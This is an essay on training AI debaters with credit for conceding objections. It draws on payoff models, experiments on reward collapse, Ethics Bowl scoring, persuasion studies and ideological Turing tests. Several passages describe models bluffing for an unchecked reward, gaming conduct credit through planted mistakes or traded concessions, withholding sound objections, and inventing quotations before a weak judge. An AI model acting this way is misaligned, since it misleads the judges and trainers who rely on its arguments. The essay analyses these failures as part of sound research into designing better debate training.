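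Credit works better when it grows with the objection's weight. If A earns half the weight of each objection it concedes, it concedes sound objections of every size, and it concedes unsound ones only when they weigh less than about 1.3, which earns it very little. However, the judge now has to estimate weights, and A might exaggerate a minor objection's weight to earn more by conceding it. A gains nothing by this if the same estimate also counts in the verdict, because it loses two points in the verdict for each point of credit it earns. A could gain if one judge scores conduct and another gives the verdict.

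The trainer could also drop the credit and raise the penalty. At a weight of 10 with no credit, A concedes the sound objection once the penalty passes about 6.7, and the unsound one only once it passes 40. A penalty gives nobody a reason to collect admissions, but a debater who is right loses more when the judge makes a mistake. Raising the penalty from 2 to 10 increases the average loss from contesting the unsound objection from 2.4 to 4.

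The model leaves out any trust that A gains by admitting a point, which would act like extra credit. It also assumes that a debater calculates whether to concede, whereas training only reinforces whatever behavior has earned more reward so far.

### What happened when models trained on a similar choice

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small language models on a choice between a safe reward and a risky one. In one task, a model reads a short Python program and says whether it is correct. Answering "correct" earns a fixed reward and is never checked, so a model can bluff by calling a buggy program correct and still get the reward. Answering "buggy" earns a different reward, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails.

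A model's expected reward for trying to expose a bug is the reward for success multiplied by its success rate before training. Comparing this with the fixed reward predicts what the model will learn. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They count a run as collapsed if the model ends up giving the honest answer at most 20% of the time. No run collapsed when the expected reward was larger than the fixed one, but when it was well below, runs collapsed in six of the seven conditions.

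Flat credit for conceding resembles the fixed payment, because a debater can collect it without showing that the objection was sound. Defending a claim resembles the search for a failing input, because it takes work and may not succeed. If the parallel holds, generous flat credit could train a debater to stop defending claims that deserve a defense.

The payoff model treats every objection as a separate decision, so it misses an effect seen in the experiments, where training on buggy programs changed how models answered on correct ones. When the reward for exposing a bug, multiplied by the success rate before training, was three times the fixed payment, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy, although that answer could earn nothing on a correct program. A trainer who rewards only concessions to sound objections might likewise set the reward too high and find that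 the debater starts to concede unsound ones as well.

They also compared rewards from a checker with random rewards that had the same average at the start of training. On one set of logic puzzles, with the risky answer worth slightly less than the safe one, all four runs with the checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while all four with random rewards collapsed. The checker's rewards rose as the model's attempts improved, but the random rewards did not. A judge who can't tell a good defence from a bad one is giving something like random rewards, so a debater may stop defending its claims before it has learned to do it well.

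The remedy was to reward the honest answer generously at first and reduce the reward later. On the harder logic puzzles, three runs that followed this schedule stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where the same model, trained at that level from the start, fell to between 4% and 15%. A debate trainer could try the same with credit for conceding, but nothing can check a moral argument the way a program could check every certificate in these puzzles.

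### Debaters who trade concessions

Debaters who earn credit for conduct can both gain from easy concessions. Suppose B remarks that a roast dinner is a pleasant occasion. A concedes this, then makes an equally harmless point for B to concede. If each point weighs 0.5 and the flat credit is 5, each debater loses 0.5 by its own concession, gains 0.5 from the other's, and receives the credit of 5. Self-play will reinforce this habit even if neither debater plans it, because it raises both scores.

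If the trainer scores the difference in credit between the two debaters, the exchange earns nothing for either of them. That also removes B's reason to supply easy objections, because when A conceded, B would gain 0.5 in the verdict but lose 5 in credit.

But B now has a reason to keep quiet about some real objections too. If B has a sound objection of weight 3 and expects A to concede it, B gains 3 points in the verdict by raising it but loses 5 because A gets credit for conceding. B therefore does better by not raising it, and the judge never hears it. Setting the credit at half the weight solves this, since B would gain 3 and lose 1.5. So scoring the difference seems safe only when the credit for a concession is smaller than the objection's weight.

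A judge should also ignore admissions that nobody asked for. Otherwise, A could get credit for volunteering that meat tastes good, which B never raised as an objection, and B would have no way to prevent it.

Elasky and colleagues describe another way to keep debaters from gaining by agreeing, in reply to a commenter on their post. When the proposer and critic disagree, one can gain and the other lose. When they agree, both lose if they are both wrong, and otherwise neither gains or loses anything. If the reward for winning is as large as the penalty for losing, the critic does better by agreeing when it expects to lose and by disagreeing when it expects to win, which is close to what a trainer would want. But the trainer has to know when both debaters are wrong, and nobody can look that up for the meat question.

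The commenter also complained more broadly that a critic free to agree is no longer an adversary, and that the whole arrangement is only an elaborate grader. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate is not adversarial, and they hope to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial debate. The complaint has some force on moral questions, where a judge relies on each debater to look for flaws in the other's case, but it has less force against a debater that concedes one point and keeps attacking the rest.

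Some evidence also suggests that letting debaters avoid a win-or-lose outcome can weaken training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, preliminary debate training that allowed draws did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. The paper gives few details, and a draw settles the whole debate, so this is only weak evidence that conceding single points would have the same effect.

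### A debater with little to concede

Suppose B raises six objections to A's case and one is sound, while A raises six objections to B's case and four are sound. If the trainer rewards each concession equally, B can honestly earn four times as much reward as A because B's case is worse. A can match B's reward only by conceding objections it could have answered.

A could also make deliberate mistakes so that it can concede them. It might open by claiming that nobody who eats only plants has ever harmed an animal, wait for B to object, and then graciously withdraw the claim. With a flat credit of 5, A gains whenever the resulting objection weighs less than 5. The judge sees a debater who listens and revises, though A never believed the claim.

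Scoring how a debater responds to the sound objections it receives is fairer. If A receives one and B receives four, and each concedes all of them, both have responded perfectly. A debater who receives no sound objections neither gains nor loses. Objections still need to be weighted by importance. Otherwise, A could plant three trivial mistakes in its own case, concede the objections to them, contest the one objection that does serious damage, and claim credit for conceding three of four sound objections.

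A debater that concedes every objection would also get a perfect score, so the trainer needs to check how often it concedes unsound ones. One measure, concession discrimination, is the rate at which a debater concedes sound objections minus the rate at which it concedes unsound ones. A debater that always concedes or never concedes scores zero.

*ReCrit* (2026) proposes a similar reward for models that revisit an initial solution to a scientific problem. The reward is largest for correcting a wrong solution and smaller for keeping a right one. It penalises changing a right solution to a wrong one, which the paper calls sycophancy, and gives a weak penalty for staying wrong, since the problem may just have been too hard. *ReCrit* argues that a reward for final correctness alone cannot favour corrections without also encouraging needless changes.

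The reward for keeping a correct position is the part that helps a debater with a strong case. A could earn it by answering the health objection well, without having to find a fault to admit. This reward should probably be smaller than the reward for conceding a sound objection, as it is in *ReCrit*, because otherwise a debater may prefer to defend everything.

*ReCrit* depends on knowing which solutions are right, and a debate judge similarly has to decide which objections are sound. A judge can do this for objections about facts or logic, but not when B says that a hen's death doesn't matter in itself. A may reject that premise without making a mistake, and a judge who marked A down for refusing to concede it would be ruling on the moral question while claiming to score conduct. The score should therefore leave out objections that rest on a disputed moral premise. The judge can still expect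 A to say what follows if the premise is true.

### Holding debaters to what they concede

A debater can also concede a point and later argue as if it hadn't. For example, A might grant early in the debate that growing crops kills animals, then tell the judge in its closing turn that people who eat only plants cause no animal deaths. If the judge has forgotten the admission, A has gained credit for conceding without weakening its case.

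In the payoff model, a debater loses no points for a concession that everybody forgets. A loses 2.4 points on average by contesting the unsound objection about health, even though A usually wins. So A would do better to "concede" that objection too, even if conceding earned no credit, and then ignore the concession.

The remedy is to keep a commitment store, a running record of the claims each debater has accepted. When A concedes the point about crops, the claim that growing crops kills animals goes into the record, and A's premise that people who live on plants eat without killing comes out. A then has to replace that premise, perhaps with the claim that a plant diet kills fewer animals, which B can attack. If A later argues as if the original premise still stood, the judge can point to the entry, take back the credit and add the penalty.

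A judge should reward a concession only if it says what it grants. "B makes a fair point" commits A to nothing. The debaters shouldn't keep the record of concessions, because they may misquote each other. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic arguing before a weakened judge routinely invented quotations from the solution it was attacking, and the judge was easily swayed. A program could store the exact wording of each concession, but it would take a model or a person to notice that a phrase like "no blood on their hands" conflicts with one.

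Debaters also need a way to withdraw concessions. If A accepts B's figure for animals killed by harvesters and the figure turns out to be invented, nobody gains from holding A to it. A could announce the withdrawal, give the reason, and return the credit. If concessions were permanent, debaters would be reluctant to make them at all, because an opponent may build on an admission in ways they can't foresee. Suppose A expects to lose 4 more points later on by making an admission of weight 10. The threshold for conceding the sound objection then rises from 2.8 to 6.8, so a credit of 5 is no longer enough.

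A commitment store holds a debater to what it has accepted during the debate, so its commitments can change as the arguments do. Existing experiments bind debaters in other ways. Elasky and colleagues hold the critic to its opening decision to agree or disagree, but they don't record the points it grants afterwards. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues assigned debaters a belief and held them to it, whatever came up in the debate.

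A trainer could wait until the debate is over and reward only the concessions that still stand. But a debater could then save its concessions for its closing turn, when its opponent can no longer use them. To prevent this, a judge could give less credit for a late concession if the opponent raised the objection early, or let the opponent reply once to anything conceded in a closing turn.

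## What do concessions and fairness do among human arguers?

School and university students argue moral questions in a contest called the Ethics Bowl, where some of the points are for fairness. Researchers have also studied whether people who concede an opponent's point win over more listeners. If conceding does win over listeners, a debater rewarded for winning the verdict already has a reason to concede, and a trainer who adds credit for conceding rewards it twice.

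### Points for fairness in the Ethics Bowl

Each half of an Ethics Bowl match is about a case that raises a moral problem. One team presents its view of the case, the other team comments on it, the presenting team replies, and the judges ask the presenting team questions. The teams swap roles for the second half. iNFOnews.ca's *From debate to dialogue* explained in 2025 that organisers don't assign sides. Each team works out its own position, and the two teams may agree. In competitive debate, a team usually has to defend a side that somebody else chose, even if one of its speakers comes to agree with the other team.

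The table below shows the maximum points one judge can award a team. The college figures come from the *Ohio River Valley Judge Scoresheet*, a regional contest form from the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics (APPE). The high school figures come from the National High School Ethics Bowl's *A Guide to Organizing a Regional Competition* (2018).

| Part of the match | College | High school |
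|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 30 | 15 |
| Commentary on the other team's presentation | 10 | 10 |
| Reply to the other team's commentary | 10 | 10 |
| Answers to the judges | 10 | 20 |
| Respectful dialogue | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 60 |

Ten of the 30 points for a college presentation depend on whether the team shows "awareness and thoughtful consideration of different viewpoints", especially those that matter most to people who disagree with the team. This is close to an ideological Turing test, except that judges award the points instead of the people who disagree. These ten points and the five for respectful dialogue make up 23% of the total.

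The Canadian High School Ethics Bowl's *Ethics Bowl Scoring Rubric* gives a team 1 out of 5 for ignoring other viewpoints and 5 for discussing them with insight. But a team with "very basic awareness" of other viewpoints and an underdeveloped discussion still gets 3. A team could probably earn a 3 by saying only that some people value tradition.

The points for respectful dialogue depend more on manner. Under the National High School Ethics Bowl's *Match Scoring Criteria* (2023), judges consider whether a team shows awareness that the event is a collaborative discussion "aimed at earnestly thinking through difficult ethical issues". A combative or dismissive team gets 1 and an exceptionally collaborative one gets 5. The 2025 edition keeps this scale. Students can show this awareness without thinking earnestly about the issues themselves. APPE's *IEB Guide to Scoring for Judges and Teams*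 (2026) calls its points for civility "spirit points" and explicitly makes the way teams express disagreement the key criterion.

A trainer could learn from how these forms score manner separately from content. A college team that describes the opposing view accurately but rudely loses at most four points out of 65 for its rudeness, while a polite team that never mentions the opposing view can lose nine. If a trainer used a single mark for fairness, a judge might let politeness make up for the omission.

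Northeastern University's *Guide to Scoring* (2023) tells judges not to mark a team down because they disagree with its conclusion. Judges who agree with a team must take extra care not to iron-man it by supplying evidence or steps that it left out. In effect, the Ethics Bowl removes the verdict $v$ from the mixed reward, so teams compete only on how well they argue, not on whether they persuade the judges of their conclusions. Even a very successful Ethics Bowl would therefore not show that debaters stay fair when they are also rewarded for the verdict.

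The National High School Ethics Bowl's *How Ethics Bowl Works* names collaboration and the pursuit of truth as the competition's central values, but a high score doesn't prove that a team shares them. Students may only learn to look thoughtful, since they can prepare a paragraph about the other side in advance and deliver it respectfully. The judges' questions are a better test because a team that has only memorised its paragraph may struggle to say what follows from it. High school judges can give up to a third of their points for the answers. To find out whether the habit of thoughtfulness lasts, someone would have to watch former contestants argue when nobody is scoring them.

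### Mentioning an objection and answering it

The oldest evidence on whether fairness persuades comes from experiments with single-author messages. These experiments compare one-sided messages, which give only the case for their conclusion, with two-sided messages, which also mention objections and may or may not refute them. In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of 107 such studies. They covered 50 years and 20,111 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*.

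O'Keefe found that the effect of mentioning objections depends on whether the message refutes them. Outside advertising, two-sided messages that refuted the objections were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Those that didn't refute them were about as credible as one-sided messages but less persuasive. In advertising, refuting the objections made no clear difference, but few studies had tested it. Choices about the form of a message usually have small effects, so these results can't predict who will win a particular debate.

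Suppose A writes a leaflet against eating meat. A could concede that growing crops kills animals too, then either reply that a plant diet kills fewer or move on to describing slaughterhouses. O'Keefe's results suggest that, compared with a leaflet that never mentioned crops, the first version would persuade more people and the second would persuade fewer. If A has no answer to the objection, A would have to write the second version to be honest.

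These results favour steelmanning over conceding, since a debater who steelmans an argument also answers it. But they don't apply directly to AI debate. A leaflet writer can leave out objections that readers haven't thought of and mention only those that are easy to answer. In a debate, B will raise the crops point even if A doesn't, and a judge who has heard it may think worse of A for ignoring it than for admitting it.

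### Concessions in arguments between people

ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, provides evidence from arguments in which somebody does answer back. A user posts an opinion and invites others to change it. If one of them succeeds, even in part, the user awards that person a "delta" and explains why. In *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) compared replies that earned a delta with replies that didn't, taken from the same discussions and on similar topics.

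Musi and colleagues looked for concessions introduced by "but", "though", "however" or "while", in which the writer accepts or praises something the other person has said and then disagrees. An expert found 99 in winning comments and 130 in losing ones. Crowd workers labelled two more samples. The first had 78 concessions in winning comments and 101 in losing ones, and the second had 85 and 83. Only the first crowd-labelled sample showed a statistically significant difference, with more concessions in losing comments. The raw counts exaggerate the gap, because losing comments contained more of these words overall ("but" appears 5,908 times in losing comments and 4,403 times in winning ones). Musi and colleagues concluded that concessions were almost equally likely in both.

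Their definition includes much that a debate judge shouldn't count as conceding. One of their examples, "You have noble goals, but there are very real downsides", compliments the other side without granting any objection. They also didn't assess whether the points people granted were correct. Real concessions may have helped and empty ones done harm, with the two effects cancelling out.

Musi and colleagues suspect that the forum's rules explain the result. Users must not be rude or accuse each other of being unwilling to change their minds, so nearly everyone sounds charitable, and readers may treat "I see your point, but" as a routine expression. They left this explanation for later research to test. If it is correct, concessions could become less persuasive during training, because rewarding them will produce two debaters who both concede constantly. A judge who reads hundreds of such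 debates may stop noticing the concessions, while a person reading one for the first time may still notice them.

The same researchers got a different result with comments on Yahoo News. Their classifier found concessions in 49.4% of the comments that annotators had labelled persuasive and 33% of the others. But the label meant that a comment used persuasive language or was trying to persuade, whether or not it changed anyone's mind. The classifier was also poor. In a test on ChangeMyView, only 38% of the passages it flagged were concessions according to the human labels. The Yahoo result mostly shows that people who are trying to persuade often make concessions.

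On ChangeMyView, the person whose view is being challenged awards the delta. AI debates have a separate judge, and so do Intelligence Squared's public debates, where the judge is the audience. Two teams of experts give opening statements, argue with each other for about half an hour and then sum up. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the team that gains more votes wins. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) analysed 108 of these debates.

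One study of team debates tracked words that one team introduced during the discussion and the other team then used at least twice. There were about ten per debate, and winning teams adopted more of their opponents' words than losing teams did. For example, in a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", one team called millennials "digital natives". The other team replied that members of the previous generation had founded the companies that made millennials digital natives, and went on to win. A statistical model using this and similar measures picked the winner 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that used the audience's laughter and applause.

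So engaging with an opponent is correlated with winning, but most of the engagement was hostile. The researchers checked 50 of these words by hand and found that opponents had taken up 26 to challenge the point and only 7 to support it. (The rest were unclear or didn't refer to one consistent idea.) Even the link between challenging and winning may not be causal, since a team with a good reply to a point has more reason to bring it up. An audience that rewards teams for attacking each other's arguments gives them a reason to listen closely, which is useful to a judge, but little reason to admit that an argument is right.

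Kock, Jørgensen and Rørbech (1998), in *Rhetoric That Shifts Votes*, are more hopeful. They studied 37 debates on Danish television from 1975 to 1985. In each debate, about a hundred citizens voted on the issue shortly after the start and again at the end. The debaters held the views they defended. The researchers suggest that debaters who argue fairly and thoughtfully are likely to win debates like these.

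But they coded the debates themselves, knew who had won, and tested many features without a prior hypothesis. They also found strong patterns unrelated to fairness. Debaters who gazed intensely at the witnesses or the audience won 11 debates and lost none against opponents who didn't, and debaters who spoke in a monotone won one and lost ten. A written AI debate has no gaze or voice, but the judge still reacts to the wording.

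### The words that make people feel heard

Conversational receptiveness means using language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. In *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans, Minson and colleagues built an algorithm that recognises such language and used it to write a "receptiveness recipe". Writers who followed the recipe seemed more desirable as future collaborators. Readers also saw their messages as more persuasive, though people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds.

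Julia Minson, who studies disagreement at Harvard, has since summarised the recipe for a general audience, using her students' acronym H.E.A.R., in which the H stands for "hedging your claims" (Minson, 2026). A follow-up paper, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, lists the weights in a newer version of the algorithm. Phrases such as "I understand" and "you are right" have by far the largest positive weights, at about 0.26. Hedges and other signs of subjectivity have small positive weights of 0.05 or less. Negations such as "would not" have a weight of −0.071, while "because" and "therefore" have a weight of only −0.004.

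These weights make sense for keeping a conversation friendly. They would be a poor guide to conduct in a moral debate. Suppose B raises the crops point, and A could reply in either of these ways:

- "I understand your concern about crops, and you are right that it's important. I think a plant diet may sometimes be the gentler choice."
- "Growing crops kills animals, therefore my premise was false. I do not claim any more that a plant diet kills no animals, only that it kills fewer."

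The first reply has several of the phrases that the algorithm rewards, but it concedes nothing about whether crops kill animals. The second withdraws a premise and states its replacement, but it contains "therefore", "do not" and "only", which all count against it. Debater A could easily learn to prefer the first. A communication guide from Northwestern University advises people who want to sound receptive to limit their use of "because" and "therefore", but a judge needs those words to follow an argument.

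The researchers are interested in what the listener perceives. "What only counts is what people perceive when they encounter you," Minson told The Journalist's Resource. In the 2020 research, government executives whom their partners and the algorithm rated as receptive also came across as better teammates and advisers. The executives' own ratings of their receptiveness didn't predict these impressions. People evidently can't tell very well whether they sound receptive, and listeners can't directly observe a speaker's actual receptiveness.

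There is some evidence that receptive language affects how people engage with each other. In one experiment from the follow-up, which had 17,184 participants across its studies, training one person to write receptively made a political opponent write more receptively too. The opponent didn't only repeat the same kind of phrase, but might, for instance, respond to hedging by expressing more agreement. The researchers take this as a sign that the opponent was engaging more deeply with the other person's view. That is plausible for people who want to get on with each other. It is weaker evidence about two copies of a model in self-play, which may learn to exchange such phrases simply because they are rewarded for it.

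The evidence on persuasion is weaker than the evidence on goodwill. Luo (2023) reports a study of disagreements about COVID-19 vaccines in which people trained to sound receptive were as persuasive as people told to persuade as well as they could, but no more so. However, the receptive speakers' counterparts were more interested in hearing their views on other topics.

### Balanced speech and the audience

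Politicians also change how balanced they sound. Psychologists measure this with integrative complexity, a score for whether a text recognises several sides of an issue and connects them. In 1981, Philip Tetlock compared American presidents' speeches from before and after they won office, covering campaigns from William McKinley's to Gerald Ford's. He wanted to know whether the presidents' thinking had changed or only the impression they were trying to make. Scientific American's *Your Favorite Candidate Speaks Simplistically* used his study to predict that the 2016 candidates would probably drop their simple style by the day after the election. A change that quick would have to come mostly from a new audience or purpose, because people don't learn to see more sides of an issue overnight.

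Politicians sound simpler when they are seeking votes and more balanced once elected. They may be wrong about what voters like, but they have a lot of practice, and their behaviour suggests that balance doesn't help when the reward depends on the verdict.

Balanced speech is probably not always a performance. *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons* (Tetlock, 1984) analysed interviews with 89 members of the British parliament. Moderate socialists discussed policy in more complex terms than moderate conservatives, who used more complex terms than extreme conservatives and extreme socialists. The interviews were confidential, so the differences can't be only a show for voters, although the members may still have wanted to impress the interviewer.

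A politician may also think differently in different circumstances. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of more than 30 years of this research, treats integrative complexity as a state that depends on the situation, distinct from a person's stable tendency to think in complex terms. On this view, a politician who gives a one-sided speech in October may be thinking one-sidedly at the time. A judge who sees only the speech can't tell whether the politician is thinking that way or deliberately simplifying.

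### Paying for fairness twice

Whether a trainer has reason to give credit for fair conduct therefore depends on how judges respond to it. If sounding fair already persuades them, a debater who does it gains twice, in the verdict and in the conduct score. If it doesn't, a debater who honestly admits a valid objection loses votes for doing so and needs the credit to make up the loss.

Both mistakes can occur in the payoff example from the previous section. There, A concedes the sound objection about crops if conceding earns more than 2.8 points, and the unsound one about health if conceding earns more than 7.6, so a credit of 5 led it to concede only the sound one. Suppose that conceding also makes the judge trust A more, which adds 3 points in the verdict. Conceding then earns 8 points and A concedes both objections, so the credit is too large. With no credit, A would have conceded only the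 sound one. If conceding instead makes A look weak and loses it 3 points, conceding earns only 2 and A contests both objections, so the same credit is too small.

In studies of human arguers, phrases such as "I understand" make a good impression whatever follows them, and raising an objection in order to refute it seems to persuade, so debaters already have some reason to do both. But admitting an objection and leaving it unanswered seems to lose votes. If judges of AI debates react in the same way, a trainer should give A credit for what it admits and withdraws, and little or none for doing so politely. However, none of these studies compared concessions to sound objections with concessions to unsound ones, and most of them weren't about moral questions.

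A trainer could measure how concessions and courtesy affect judges before setting any credit for concessions. One group of judges would read a debate in which A denies that growing crops kills animals. A second group would read the same debate, except that A plainly admits it. A third would read a version in which A thanks B for an excellent point but concedes nothing. If A won the most votes with the third version, the trainer would know that judges were already rewarding courtesy.

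## What does passing an ideological Turing test show?

Ethics Bowl judges can award points for considering other viewpoints without asking anyone who holds them. In an ideological Turing test (ITT), people who hold the viewpoint decide who passes, so a debater can't pass just by being polite. But ordinary people pass such tests quite often with no training, which makes it less clear what passing shows.

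### Reasons that the other side accepts

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of three issues that divide the British: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that someone on the other side might. Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side, rated their agreement with these reasons from 1 to 7. Ten people from each side rated each reason, without being told which side its author was on.

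The researchers defined a pass in two ways. Under the absolute criterion, a reason passes if people who hold the view agree or strongly agree with it (a rating of 6 or 7). Under the relative criterion, it passes if they rate it at least as highly as their average for their own side's reasons, rounded to the nearest point. The table shows how often reasons passed when their writers argued for the other side.

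| Authors | Writing as | Absolute criterion | Relative criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of Covid vaccines | Supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of Covid vaccines | Opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | Leave voters | 44% | 66% |

Under the relative criterion, more than half of the reasons passed on every issue, and neither side did clearly better. Brand and colleagues point out that this could mean people are surprisingly good at speaking for their opponents, or surprisingly bad at giving reasons their own side accepts.

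Vegans look much worse than non-vegans under the absolute criterion because non-vegans gave even their own side's reasons an average of only 4.49, slightly less than the 4.55 they gave to reasons for being vegan. The relative threshold is 4.49 rounded to 4, "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass under the relative criterion with reasons that left non-vegans indifferent. Vegans gave their own side's reasons an average of 6.00, so anyone writing as a vegan had to reach 6 under either criterion.

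This matters if a trainer scores A's account of why people eat meat by the share of meat-eaters who agree with it. A will lose points for reporting reasons that meat-eaters give but don't feel strongly about. The trainer needs to know how meat-eaters rate each other's reasons before deciding that A has been unfair.

People can also agree with a reason without recognising it as their own. A could write that people should be free to choose what they eat. Most meat-eaters would agree, and so would many vegetarians, but that reason hardly explains why anyone eats meat.

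Before anyone rated the reasons, the researchers also put them into the first person and removed insults. One author had called opponents of vaccines idiots who think they will become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." This editing is a sensible way to test whether people know the other side's reasons, but it means that an author could pass while writing with open contempt.

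Contempt seems to be slightly less common among people who pass. On veganism and Brexit, the researchers also asked the authors what they thought of the other side. On Brexit, 38% of those who failed and 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant. On veganism, the share who rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral was 44% for those who failed and 70% for those who passed under the absolute criterion, but 56% and 58% under the relative criterion. The larger difference is probably mostly because far more non-vegans than vegans passed under the absolute criterion, and vegans have more reason to think that the other side is doing something immoral.

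Brand and colleagues also predicted that people would pass more often if they frequently read about the issue or discussed it with people who disagreed, but they found no sign of this. On veganism, people who did either more often were less likely to pass under the absolute criterion, though this may again be because vegans discuss veganism more than others do.

### Posing as a Democrat or a Republican

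Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment by Jason Dana, Adam Mastroianni and Kris Nichols that is closer to Caplan's original idea, in which readers try to spot impostors. They asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers had to lie, and offered a bonus to those who convinced most of their readers. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements and earned up to $4 for telling the real ones from the fakes.

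The readers might as well have tossed coins, even when a statement claimed to come from their own party. The researchers measured this with a statistic called $d'$ ("d-prime"). If $H$ is the share of real statements that readers call real, and $F$ is the share of fake statements that they call real, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose readers call 60% of the real statements real and also 60% of the fakes. Then $d'$ is zero, because hearing a reader say "real" tells you nothing about the statement. In the experiment, $d'$ was close to zero for readers from both parties.

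Readers also called too many statements real overall, so the trainer needs genuine statements for comparison, as with the ratings on veganism. Even if 60% of meat-eaters thought a meat-eater had written A's statement, that might be a failure, because 80% might say the same of statements meat-eaters really wrote.

Readers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and writers couldn't predict how well their own statements would do. Strong partisans and moderates were equally good at posing as the other side. Living among members of the other party, or having them as friends and relatives, made little or no difference.

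The fakes did differ from the real statements, though. A lasso regression, a statistical model that keeps only the text features useful for prediction, sorted them correctly about 70% of the time. Several other methods did no better than chance, but the researchers later improved on the 70% by adding BERT, a language model. If a trainer used a classifier like this to score an ITT, A could raise its score by removing the features the classifier relied on, without describing anyone's reasons more accurately. GPT-4 would have been a poor substitute for the human readers. When it judged 48 of the statements in May 2024, it was even more likely than people to judge them genuine.

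There is one contrary result, cited in a footnote in Experimental History. In *The Straw Man Effect*, Mike Yeomans, who also worked on the receptiveness algorithm, found that people do badly when they pretend to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance law. The footnote suggests this may be due to the choice of issue, or to the difference between listing arguments and writing a whole statement. The second explanation can't be complete, because Brand and colleagues also asked people to list reasons and most of those reasons passed. The issue may matter more, because almost everyone knows what the two parties stand for, but someone can have strong feelings about a health insurance law without knowing how its critics or supporters think it works.

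A hundred words also give an impostor few chances to make a mistake. A commenter on the post objected that nobody could tell whether a real Republican had written "I am a Republican", and that a paragraph isn't very different. The judge in Turing's original test could ask questions, and Caplan's readers could do so for an hour. The researchers agree that fakers might fail if they had to write 1,000 words or answer questions, although genuine partisans might then look suspicious too.

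A judge's questions could expose a weak imitation of a meat-eater. Suppose A, posing as one, says it worries about getting enough iron, and the judge asks whether it would give up meat if iron tablets were free. A real meat-eater might well say no, because they also like meat and iron was only one of their reasons. A may say yes if it treats the worry about iron as a premise in an argument.

Brand and colleagues say of their own test that successful mimicry doesn't reveal what the mimic believes. Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, passed a much harder version in 1978. He posed as a white supremacist on the telephone and talked his way into the Ku Klux Klan, while a white colleague played him in person. By the end, the local chapter was trying to put him in charge. Stallworth clearly understood how Klan members thought, and he was investigating them because he rejected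 their views.

### Imitation without consideration

When a person passes an ITT, we tend to assume they have made an effort to understand the other side. A language model may pass without that effort. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, some of it by people explaining why they eat meat. Writing like a meat-eater is close to what this training teaches, so a model may do it well without considering whether meat-eaters are right.

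How much a pass tells us depends on how often someone who hadn't considered the view would pass anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people who have seriously considered a view can pass as a holder of it, and 30% of people who haven't. If we begin by thinking that both are equally likely, a pass raises the probability that a person has considered the view to

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3} = 70\%.$$

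For a language model, the two figures might be 95% and 90%. A pass then raises the probability from 50% to only about 51%.

But the experiments suggest that passing is weaker evidence of effort in people than it seems. People who said they often read about an issue, or discussed it with opponents, passed no more often than others. Dana, Mastroianni and Nichols suspect that their writers did well because everybody hears about Democrats and Republicans all the time. If so, people can also pass by repeating what they have heard, and the imitation objection applies to them too, though less strongly.

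A pass makes it unlikely that A is ignorant of the other side's view or holds a crude caricature of it. If A thought that people eat meat because they enjoy cruelty, meat-eaters would reject its account. Suppose half of debaters have an accurate picture of meat-eaters and half have a caricature, and that 90% of the first group pass and 10% of the second. A pass then raises the probability that A's picture is accurate from 50% to 90%. A judge who wants to know why people eat meat can therefore put more trust in A's account, whether or not A has ever been tempted by their view.

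A model that passes once could still caricature a group in another way, by giving every member the same reasons. Suppose it writes statements as a hundred different meat-eaters, and every one mentions taste, iron and their mother's cooking. Meat-eaters would accept any one of them. But a judge who read all hundred would conclude that meat-eaters think alike, and would never hear from a hill farmer who thinks that grazing is the best use of poor land. Brand and colleagues argue that the value of open-mindedness lies more in knowing the variety of reasons people have than in being able to construct the best one. A trainer could test for this by asking A for many statements and checking whether the reasons vary as much as they do among real meat-eaters.

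Passing an ideological Turing test isn't enough to show that A took B's side seriously before arguing against it. A's next argument is better evidence. Suppose A gives an excellent account of what shared meals mean to families, then tells the judge that habit can't justify killing. That reply addresses habit rather than the reason A just described. A could have written it without the account, so the account gets A a good score on the test without improving the debate.

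### How evenly models speak for both sides

Anthropic has adopted the ITT as an aim for its Claude models. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should be able to give the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and equates this with passing an ITT, or "describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support". But giving the best case for a view and passing an ITT can be different tasks, since many meat-eaters wouldn't recognise the argument about well-kept animals as their view.

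Anthropic instead tests whether a model responds equally well to two requests on the same political topic from opposite sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Another model compares the two responses for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The 2025 evaluation used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader.

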